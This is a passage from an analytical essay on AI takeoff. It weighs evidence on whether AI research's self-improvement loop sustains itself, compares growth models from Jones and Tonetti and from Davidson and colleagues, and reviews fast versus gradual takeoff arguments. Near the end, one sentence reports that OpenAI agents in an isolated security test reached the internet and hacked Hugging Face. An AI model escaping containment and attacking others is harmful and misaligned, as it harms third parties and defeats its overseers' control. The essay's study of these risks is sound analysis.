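A company whose progress has doubled in speed may still depend on adding chips and staff every year. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that would keep speeding up even if these outside inputs stopped growing. METR's finding doesn't establish this, because it rules out only faster growth in training compute, which could still have been growing at the old rate.

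The test follows one cycle of the loop. In past data, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the company's research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear help at the start. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), while 15 percent a point would have required a ninefold gain. At 9 percent, doubling algorithmic efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, so each pass through the loop adds less than the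 one before. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports their conclusion. But the threshold depends heavily on *r*. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 percent. The same 9 percent would then be enough. So "not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but a different estimate of *r* could overturn it.

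Cunningham and colleagues wrote before METR's report, but its newer figures probably don't put the loop over the threshold by themselves. Even if we believed that staff had become 12 times as productive, the gain would average at least 15 percent a point only if the newest model scored no more than 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above it, and the unreleased models are presumably further ahead. But an average since early 2025 could hide a much larger gain from the latest few points, which is the gain that determines whether the loop can sustain itself now.

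### Which parts have closed?

The loop is closed for some narrow jobs, such as making a small model train faster. It is close to closed for coding and running larger experiments, which agents can do, though people still check much of the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The loop is still open for choosing a question, recognizing a dead end and making the most important advances in training a leading model.

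AI research as a whole isn't a closed loop, and mathematics may become one first because it has better verifiers and doesn't need costly training runs. AI research stands out mainly because closing even part of its loop can speed up the rest.

Anthropic's index can't show whether the loop sustains itself, since AI could lead nearly all the work while waits for chips or supervisors still held up progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the budget goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. These figures would help reveal bottlenecks, but a randomized trial inside an AI company would be a more direct test. Similar teams would get the same chips and number of weeks, but AI models a few ECI points apart. If each extra point led to well over 15 percent more improvement in real training methods, that would be strong evidence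 for self-sustaining acceleration, at least if *r* is near 1. The trial would have to run long enough for teams to choose what to work on, or it would mostly measure the engineering that agents can already do.

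## Do fast domains lift the whole economy, or do slow ones hold it back?

Even if AI research sped itself up, most of the economy would still consist of other work, such as building houses, nursing patients and moving goods. Economists disagree about how much a few very fast domains can speed up the rest. In one 2026 model, slow tasks keep growth near its old rate for decades, while in another from the same year, automating all software research and 5 percent of everything else makes growth explosive within six years.

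Explosive growth means that the growth rate keeps rising until economic output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Real output can't be infinite, so in practice growth would accelerate until it hit a limit the model leaves out, such as energy or land.

### Why unlimited software might add 2 percent

The slower forecast comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft from March that they mark as preliminary. (Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, is not the Benjamin Jones who modelled a single research field.) They treat output as the joint result of many tasks:

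*Y* = *Z* × (Σ *a*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is how much of task *i* gets done, *a*ᵢ is the task's importance and *Z* covers other influences on productivity. *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Machines and people can both do a task:

*Y*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ*L*ᵢ

Here *K*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ are the machines and labour assigned to the task, and *m*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are how productive they are at it. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3. In an economy with two equally important tasks, making one of them limitless would raise output by at most about 35 percent.

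If AI makes a group of tasks limitless and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), where *s* is the group's share of GDP:

| Limitless tasks | Share of GDP | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If *σ* were 1, every entry would be infinite. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, said that unlimited software would make the country "just 2% richer". That figure assumes a *σ* of 0.5, and with the paper's own value of 0.3, the gain is less than 1 percent.

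These calculations assume that workers stay in their current jobs. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. If they doubled the workforce for the remaining human work and were as good at it as the people already doing it, while the stock of machines stayed the same, the gain with *σ* at 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. Many of them would be worse at it, so the gain would probably fall between those two figures. The 2 percent also measures what the country pays for software today, so it is a poor guide to what better software might invent.

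The evidence that *σ* is below 1 is fairly good. Most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite for how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that *σ* must be lower still, because those estimates include firms moving tasks from people to machines. The share of American business income earned by computers also suggests a low *σ*. It fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper. However, the figures end too early to reflect much of the spending on AI data centres.

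### What automation added to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more machines and more hours of work don't account for. They split it like this:

productivity growth = *b* + *s* × *d*

*b* is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, *s* is now capital's share of income, and *d* is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Essentially all of the growth therefore came from machines. As an example of how little people have improved at some tasks, the paper suggests that a graduate today is probably not much better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix by hand.

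They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would have hardly mattered. This matches Benjamin Jones's conclusion about research, that the breadth of automation matters more than extreme ability.

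The 87 percent is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the yearly gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the result would disappear. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave six weeks before the March draft, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

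### Two simulated futures

To project the future, the model adds research, which is funded by a fixed share of output and produces ideas. These ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, so machines take over more tasks, output rises and more money goes to research. Ideas also get harder to find, so in the long run each 1 percent of progress takes 3 percent more research effort.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical trend in private business, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

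In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the later version Jones presented in his talk, growth in 2040 is 13 percent.

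Jones and Tonetti also vary how many tasks machines can eventually do. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the first simulation, these two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. So even if the model is right, we can't learn from the past whether the last few tasks can be automated.

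In the middle case, where the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, the outcome depends on a number called Φ (phi). When total output rises by 1 percent, the research and automation it pays for eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second.

The 0.95 estimate for Φ may be too low. It depends on a long-run capital share of 36 percent, but the draft's formula and listed parameters give 41 percent, which would raise Φ to about 1.13. Growth would then eventually explode, though probably only after more than a century.

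### When research loops feed one another

The faster forecast is by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has separate sectors for research on software, chips (hardware) and everything else, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive when this sum is greater than 1:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A)

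- f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over in producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (A).
- β is how strongly the returns to research diminish. If β is 2, research effort has to rise by 2 percent for each further 1 percent of progress.
- α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share, about 0.6.

We can understand the sum by following a 1 percent rise in AI's total capacity, which depends on the number and quality of chips and the quality of software. The extra capacity raises software research effort by f_S percent, which improves software by f_S/β_S percent. Chips improve by f_H/β_H percent in the same way.

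Other research raises productivity across the economy by f_A/β_A percent. The extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again, and dividing the productivity gain by labour's share gives the total increase in output. AI that produces goods and services adds another f_Y percent to output, after the same rounds of investment. Higher output also funds more chips. If all these effects together raise AI's capacity by more than the 1 percent rise that started the process, each round of growth is bigger than the last.

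With β_S at 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1, the sums are:

| What AI automates | Sum |
|---|---|
| All software research | 1.00 |
| All research outside software and chips | 0.54 |
| All production of goods and services | 1.00 |
| 20% of chip research | 1.00 |
| 13.3% of everything | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

Automating software research alone only just reaches the threshold for explosive growth. Automating chip research has by far the largest effect, because a β of 0.2 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles chip performance five times, a 32-fold improvement. Automating 11 percent of chip research would contribute as much toward explosive growth as automating all research in medicine, agriculture and every other field outside computing.

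But chip research depends partly on factories and physical tests. Engineers can simulate a circuit on a computer, but they have to test a new manufacturing process on real silicon, and that silicon can spend months in a factory. They also need machines that only a few companies know how to build. So the loop that counts for most in the formula may be much harder to close than the software loop.

The result for software depends heavily on β_S, which is 1 divided by the *r* used in estimates of a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At those values, software research alone would be enough for growth to explode. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, *r* has to be only about 0.67. At 0.4, the low end of the range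 in earlier estimates, the sum is 0.73 and growth doesn't explode. Even a sum above 1 might not stay above 1, since Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of human labour, chips or data could weaken the loops over time.

Davidson and colleagues simulated full automation of software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere, and growth exploded within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation it took 40 years, even though their loop was much stronger, with a Φ of 2.06 compared with 1.33. Much of the difference comes from the starting growth rate. In a simple model with one loop, growth explodes after roughly 1/((1 − 1/*F*) × *g*) years, where *F* is the loop's strength and *g* is the starting growth rate. A strength of 2.06 and a growth rate of 4.2 percent give 46 years. For a strength of 1.33 to give six years, the starting rate has to be about 67 percent, or roughly doubling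 every year. National economies grow far more slowly than that, but AI algorithms improve even faster by Cunningham and colleagues' preferred estimate.

### Forethought's odds for three AI loops

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how likely each of three loops is to sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, once AI has taken over the human work in it:

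| Loop | What AI does | Estimated *r* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves AI software | About 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chipmaking equipment | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | Above 1 | 80% |

The figure for chip technology shows how rough these estimates are. Forethought starts with an *r* of about 5 from past data and reduces it to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles *r* to 6 because better chips also allow smarter AI, and lowers it to 4 because ideas get harder to find. Some experts think today's chips are approaching physical limits, which could lower *r* further.

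In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves pushes *r* above 1 unless raw materials become scarce. The production loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it could easily be the last to start, because it needs robots that can build a chip factory without people.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the two technology loops together and 90 percent for all three. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be about 83 percent for the two and 97 percent for all three. Forethought's figures are lower partly because the loops share risks. For example, extra intelligence might not help research much, which would weaken all three.

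Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. The note draws on work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the four people who wrote Davidson and colleagues' paper, so it isn't independent support for that paper's model.

### How fast does automation have to be?

The formula behind Davidson and colleagues' threshold effectively sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1. Suppose AI automates 20 percent of chip research tasks and does those tasks a million times faster. With an elasticity of 1, chip research as a whole goes about 16 times faster. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, it goes at most 10 percent faster, or 38 percent if the people AI replaces move to the remaining tasks. So we shouldn't take the 20 percent threshold literally if chip research has serious bottlenecks.

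Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give a sense of how fast that is. When capital's share of income is stable and other influences have faded, growth in output per person is

*h* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)

*h* is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, which they set at 0.5 percent a year, and *x* is the rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear. With *σ* at 0.3, this gives:

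| Time for the number of human tasks to halve | Growth per person |
|---|---|
| 41 years (private business since 1950) | 2.9% a year |
| 17 years (the computer industry since 1987) | 6.5% |
| 10 years | 10% |
| 3.4 years | 30% |

(Actual growth since 1950 was lower than 2.9 percent because other influences were slightly negative.)

Each halving of the tasks left to humans multiplies output per person by about 2.7. If the halvings take equal amounts of time, the growth rate stays constant. It accelerates only if each halving comes sooner than the last. If the first takes three years, the second a year and a half, and so on, no human tasks remain after six years. Growth could therefore explode within six years despite strong bottlenecks, but only if AI takes over essentially every task by then, including physical work.

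*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that AI research can keep accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but if capability doesn't also improve, people become the limiting factor at the tasks AI can't do. Greater capability lets automated researchers do more kinds of tasks but doesn't increase their supply.

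*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the work of Davidson and colleagues with models in which bottlenecks keep growth down. But growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last human tasks are automated, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Jones writes in an essay that it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but that the vast majority of weak links must be removed first.

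### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", because a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years earlier. He was responding to an earlier draft, but his objections apply to the later one too.

Coey's best objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, while real companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Charles Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But high returns don't guarantee a solution, as Nelson's examples of valuable but unsolved problems show.

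Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI can't improve itself separately from everything else. Davidson and colleagues' model has separate sectors for software and chips, which largely addresses this objection.

A third objection is that AI may change the research process itself, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The model's results are very sensitive to this. If a 1 percent advance took 2 percent more research effort instead of 3, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.42 in the private business simulation, and growth would eventually explode. Even then, the explosion would be generations away, because the loop starts slowly.

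Coey's proposal to add digital workers as a third kind of input seems less important. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would mostly act like faster-improving machines, which the computer simulation covers. He also suggests that people and AI might do bottleneck tasks together, so better AI would raise human productivity even where it can't replace anyone. That could matter a lot in medicine or teaching, but if the human part of a task is essential, that part becomes the bottleneck.

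The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes its inputs. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario from Jones's talk. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the important question is when robots will match people at general work. The blog predicts this will happen around the end of the decade, because robot software can now learn and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

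The point about elasticity is right if machines take over everything, but *σ* still makes an enormous difference if they take over almost everything, as the row for 95 percent of GDP shows. Growth of 30 percent would also require the number of human tasks to halve every 3.4 years, about five times as fast as in the computer industry. The blog replies that past data can't show this, because they end between 2017 and 2023 and AI crossed an important threshold in general learning only about a decade ago.

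Recent progress in software makes the old automation rate look too low for cognitive work, but the evidence for physical work is much weaker. The blog assumes that METR's measurements of rapidly growing AI abilities carry over to physical tasks, but METR found much slower growth in self-driving when it compared domains. Charles Jones also uses the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race showed they could work.

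### The few numbers that matter

The two models share some important assumptions, so only a few numbers account for most of the gap between their forecasts:

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns in general research | 3 | 3.1 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.3 | 1 in the main condition |
| Software and chip research | Part of one stock of ideas | Separate, with much weaker diminishing returns |
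| Pace of automation | Gradual, as machines become cheaper than people | All of software research, 5% of the rest |
| Starting speed | Growth of the whole economy | Trends in AI progress |

The evidence on substitution favours Jones and Tonetti. Demirer and colleagues found similarly strong bottlenecks in software production, where people might expect them to be weakest. Davidson and colleagues treat software and chips more realistically, since both have improved far faster than the average technology. A model with both features would probably forecast very fast progress in computing and a much slower response elsewhere until robots and other machines took over most physical work.

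The biggest remaining disagreement is about the pace of automation, which should be measurable. According to a count made by asking ChatGPT, people still did 19 percent of tasks in American business in 2023. At the average pace since 1950, that share would fall to about 17 percent by 2030. If it instead halved every 3.4 years starting in 2026, it would fall to about 8 percent by 2030. Economists could distinguish between these two paths by repeating the count in 2030, although they would need a more reliable method than asking ChatGPT.

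## Does uneven progress mean a fast or a gradual takeoff?

AI might far exceed human researchers within two years while most hospitals, schools and building firms keep working much as before for another twenty. Takeoff would then be fast in what AI can do and gradual in how the economy uses it. People who argue about takeoff are often talking about different ones of these, so some of their disagreements are smaller than they seem. The main disagreement is about what happens to the slow domains once the fast ones have been automated.

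### Gradual: institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject fast takeoff. They call this their median expectation and haven't put probabilities on it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

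Their argument splits the path from a new method to its effects into stages. A talk that Narayanan gave in July 2026, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), has four of them, with software as the example:

1. Methods: language models get better at writing code.
2. Products: companies build coding agents that make this ability usable.
3. Early adoption: programmers try the agents and find out what works.
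4. Adaptation: firms and whole industries reorganize around the new tool.

Narayanan claims that adaptation to AI takes decades and hasn't really started, even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners first swapped the steam engine for an electric generator and left everything else in place, which didn't work well. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. This also required changes in how they trained and hired people, as well as new labour laws.

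A major new technology can add little to growth at first. The steam engine added only about 0.2 percent a year to productivity growth for 20 years in the mid-19th century, and 0.38 percent a year for the next 20, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of an essay by Charles Jones, reports that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since 1870, and that electrification, antibiotics and computers did not change that rate.

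*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow effects don't make a technology normal, because a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This is fair, but it is an objection to the word "normal" more than to the forecast of slow effects.

A more serious reply is that an AI company can go through all four stages internally. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, without waiting for customers, regulators or labour law. So the stages may slow the adoption of AI in hospitals without slowing AI self-improvement. Narayanan partly accepts this, saying his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

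In a September 2026 Substack note, Narayanan responded to people who saw Anthropic's index of AI-led research as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He expects that AI can eventually do any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He cites software as a precedent. Many teams already have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they ship only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. Demirer and colleagues' figures on releases and app use support this.

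Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will end up with similar ideas, so the field will learn less even though each researcher produces more. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

His general claim is that the bottlenecks are outside the AI system. For example, Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes driverless Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Engineers find problems like this by putting cars on real streets, and the next version has to wait for what they learn. But a model that practises mathematics against a proof checker needs no customers, so the claim fits driving and medicine well but not mathematics.

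### No single takeoff: each task has its own speed

Jason Wei, who proposed verifier's law, has argued in a talk that there won't be a single takeoff in which everything speeds up together, because AI improves at different rates on different tasks. On this view, AI could far surpass people at proving theorems years before it can fix a sink.

METR's comparison of domains partly supports this, since self-driving was improving much more slowly than software. But computer use was far behind software but was improving at a similar rate, which is the best evidence against Wei's view. More computing power and better training methods probably lift many digital tasks at once, especially since developers use the same model for nearly all of them.

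This shared cause matters because AI research could speed it up. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months in software and every 20 months in self-driving, and AI then makes AI research ten times as fast. If nothing else limited progress, the doubling times would fall to 12 days and two months. Self-driving would still be five times slower than software, as Wei says, but anyone living through it would call both a takeoff. If half of the original 20 months was road testing that can't go any faster, self-driving would take 11 months to double, making it about 27 times slower than software.

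Differences in speed between fields don't by themselves rule out a fast takeoff. Wei's conclusion also requires most tasks to depend on something that better AI research can't supply, such as road tests or patients. That is plausible for physical work but much less so for office work. Chan and colleagues take a fast takeoff seriously but partly agree with Wei. They think AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

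### Steady in AI research, sudden elsewhere

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka (2025) argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Other work matters to them mainly for raising money or attracting staff, because only progress in AI research makes later progress faster. The industry is also small and can't pursue many goals at once. He thought this was why coding agents were almost the only competent agents in 2025.

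AI research should therefore improve fairly steadily, because many talented people already work on it and would have taken any easy gains. Other jobs should change more abruptly, because easy gains are accumulating there while nobody is looking for them. A teacher or novelist might notice little change for years, then a lot at once when AI companies finish automating their own work and turn to other people's. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models could do much more outside AI research than anyone has tried to get from them.

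Paleka supports this with a short history of training. From about 2019 to 2023, developers trained models on broad internet text, and the models got better at almost everything whether or not anyone intended it. Since then, developers have relied more on carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so a model's strengths depend more on what its developers choose. Paleka expects reinforcement learning to generalize further eventually, but he doubts that it will again make models better at almost everything.

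The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that work outside AI research is a sideline for AI companies. These companies need revenue to pay for chips, and customers pay for help with many kinds of work. OpenAI's GDPval evaluation covers 44 occupations, which suggests that the company is interested in them. The neglected jobs also may not offer easy gains, since they might be neglected because they are hard to automate.

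### Commercial priority or measurability?

In Paleka's explanation, AI got good at coding first because the companies wanted it most. The competing explanation is that coding came first because tests can score it. Most of the evidence fits both. In another post, Paleka lists the research chores he would automate first, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments and spotting bugs. They are a priority because they take up a lot of researchers' time, but he also picks them because practice examples and scores for them are easy to produce.

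The two explanations come apart only where a task is wanted but hard to score, or easy to score but not much wanted:

| Task | Wanted by AI companies? | Easy to score? | Priority predicts | Measurability predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and debugging experiments | Yes | Yes | Early | Early |
| Choosing what to research | Yes | No | Early | Late |
| Controlling a power plant | Not much | Yes | Late | Early |
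| Teaching a class | Not much | No | Late | Late |

The row on choosing what to research is the most useful so far. AI companies badly want systems with good research judgment, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and had poor judgment. This favours measurability as the explanation. Paleka himself writes that it is hard to measure which ideas are good, because the results are sparse and arrive long after the idea. But Claude's improvement on Anthropic's own test of research decisions suggests that a company can make some progress on this skill if it wants it enough.

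Measurability and company priorities are difficult to treat as competing explanations, because priorities depend partly on what is easy to measure. Mathematics looks like another case where measurability matters more, since proving theorems is a strange priority for a company that only wants to automate AI research. But OpenAI evidently cares about mathematics, at least as a demonstration, and companies may have started training on it because it was easy to score.

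A company automates a task when the task is worth more to it than the cost of making attempts scoreable, whether through software tests, simulators or rubrics written by experts. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" past shortages of data. He may be right about contracts and spreadsheets, but in fields like teaching, spending more can't make results arrive sooner.

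A fairly cheap experiment could separate the explanations. Outside teams would try to improve one public model at two jobs that AI companies have neglected, one easy to score and one hard, with the same budget for each. If Paleka is right that public models have a lot of unused ability, the model should improve a good deal at both jobs. If measurability matters more, most of the gain should be in the job that is easy to score. The AI companies may also run a rougher version of this test if they finish automating their research and move hundreds of staff to law or education. If measurability matters more, AI should then improve slowly and patchily in those fields, not within a year or two.

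For now, measurability seems to explain better than priority why some parts of AI research lag behind. Priority is probably the better explanation for why good coding agents arrived before good bookkeeping agents, since bookkeeping is also digital and fairly easy to check.

### Fast: AI research first, then everything else

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the fullest recent case for taking a fast takeoff seriously. They argue that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it, but they don't forecast one. The paper's 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't independent of Forethought's earlier work.

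The case begins with the number of AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could produce about 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

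The estimate of 20 million AI researchers is close to an upper limit, because it uses all the computing power OpenAI has for running models and leaves none for customers. Inference Magazine guesses that AI companies use about 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments. It argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's isn't worth running, because it takes chips away from experiments. Still, 1 percent of 20 million would be 200,000 AI researchers, and the leading companies employ only thousands of human ones.

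Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months in total, and AI would then be improving more than ten times as fast as today.

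These numbers are less certain than they look. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress slows down. The calculation also assumes there are no other obstacles. By the ninth doubling, software quality would have to double in about two weeks, which is possible only if most improvements don't need a new training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

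In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes this objection precise. He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time quickly shrinks towards zero. But growth can still be very fast with a fixed generation time, so his result doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. If each generation took three months, and four in a row improved AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI would be 1,024 times better after a year.

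People also disagree about how close the loop is to sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' preferred figures imply that it would have to be a little less than twice as strong. Chan and colleagues think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes the middle view that AI does help improve itself, but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff.

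### From software to factories

A software explosion wouldn't by itself speed up physical work such as building houses, so a fast takeoff also requires much smarter AI to remove bottlenecks in the physical world. The best argument that it could is that these bottlenecks exist partly because so little thought goes into them. Millions of AI engineers could simultaneously design better robots, plan experiments that yield more data, and find substitutes for scarce materials.

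Forethought calls the physical version of this an industrial explosion, in which AI first raises output by directing human workers, and robots later take over the manual work, including building more robots and factories. The first step matters because it doesn't require good robots. An inexperienced worker with a headset and expert instructions might be able to do some skilled jobs right away.

How fast robots could take over physical work depends mostly on their starting share and doubling time. If robots did 0.1 percent of physical work and their number doubled every year, they could do all of it after about ten years. If their number doubled every four months, it would take a little over three years. But robots need motors, chips, metal and electricity, so their number can double only as fast as the slowest-growing of these supplies. A new mine or power line can take years to build, and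 intelligence can shorten only part of that time.

Chan and colleagues admit that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Inference Magazine, in an analysis from around early 2025, likewise expected that experiments would most likely be what limits research into chips, robots and medicine. It forecast that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points a year to economic growth, probably near the lower end. That would more than double America's usual growth in income per person, but it wouldn't be explosive growth.

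### Why harm could come before the benefits

Even people who expect slow growth have a reason to worry about speed. Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because getting most of the benefits requires improving nearly every link in a chain, while breaking just one can do a lot of damage.

In the growth model he built with Tonetti, a shortage of one task lowers output far more than an abundance of it raises output. With ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, making one task limitless raises output by about 5 percent. Cutting the same task to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by about 74 percent, at least until people can move workers and machines to make up the shortfall.

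Jones gives the examples of a criminal using AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Neither attack requires AI to be good at nursing, construction or other work that holds back growth. Chan and colleagues add that defence can depend more on physical work than attack does. A virus spreads by itself, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to people one at a time. In computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence, though organizations are often slow to install security fixes.

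AI has already caused harm while its effect on total economic output was still hard to see. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test in isolation got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, with no criminal behind the attack.

Jones's point is strongest for entirely digital attacks, because attackers have weak links too. AI may help with one step of a harmful project but leave the physical steps as difficult as before. Predictions of harm can also be wrong. AI as Normal Technology notes that AI hasn't manipulated elections on the scale many people feared, while the harm some people suffered from chatbot companions surprised most observers.

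Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they explain that their forecast for jobs is based on slow diffusion, and their view of misuse on a separate argument about resilience. They want society to build many defences, because keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands depends on a single point of control. Someone could therefore accept their economic forecast and still think the defences will come too late.

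### What each view predicts

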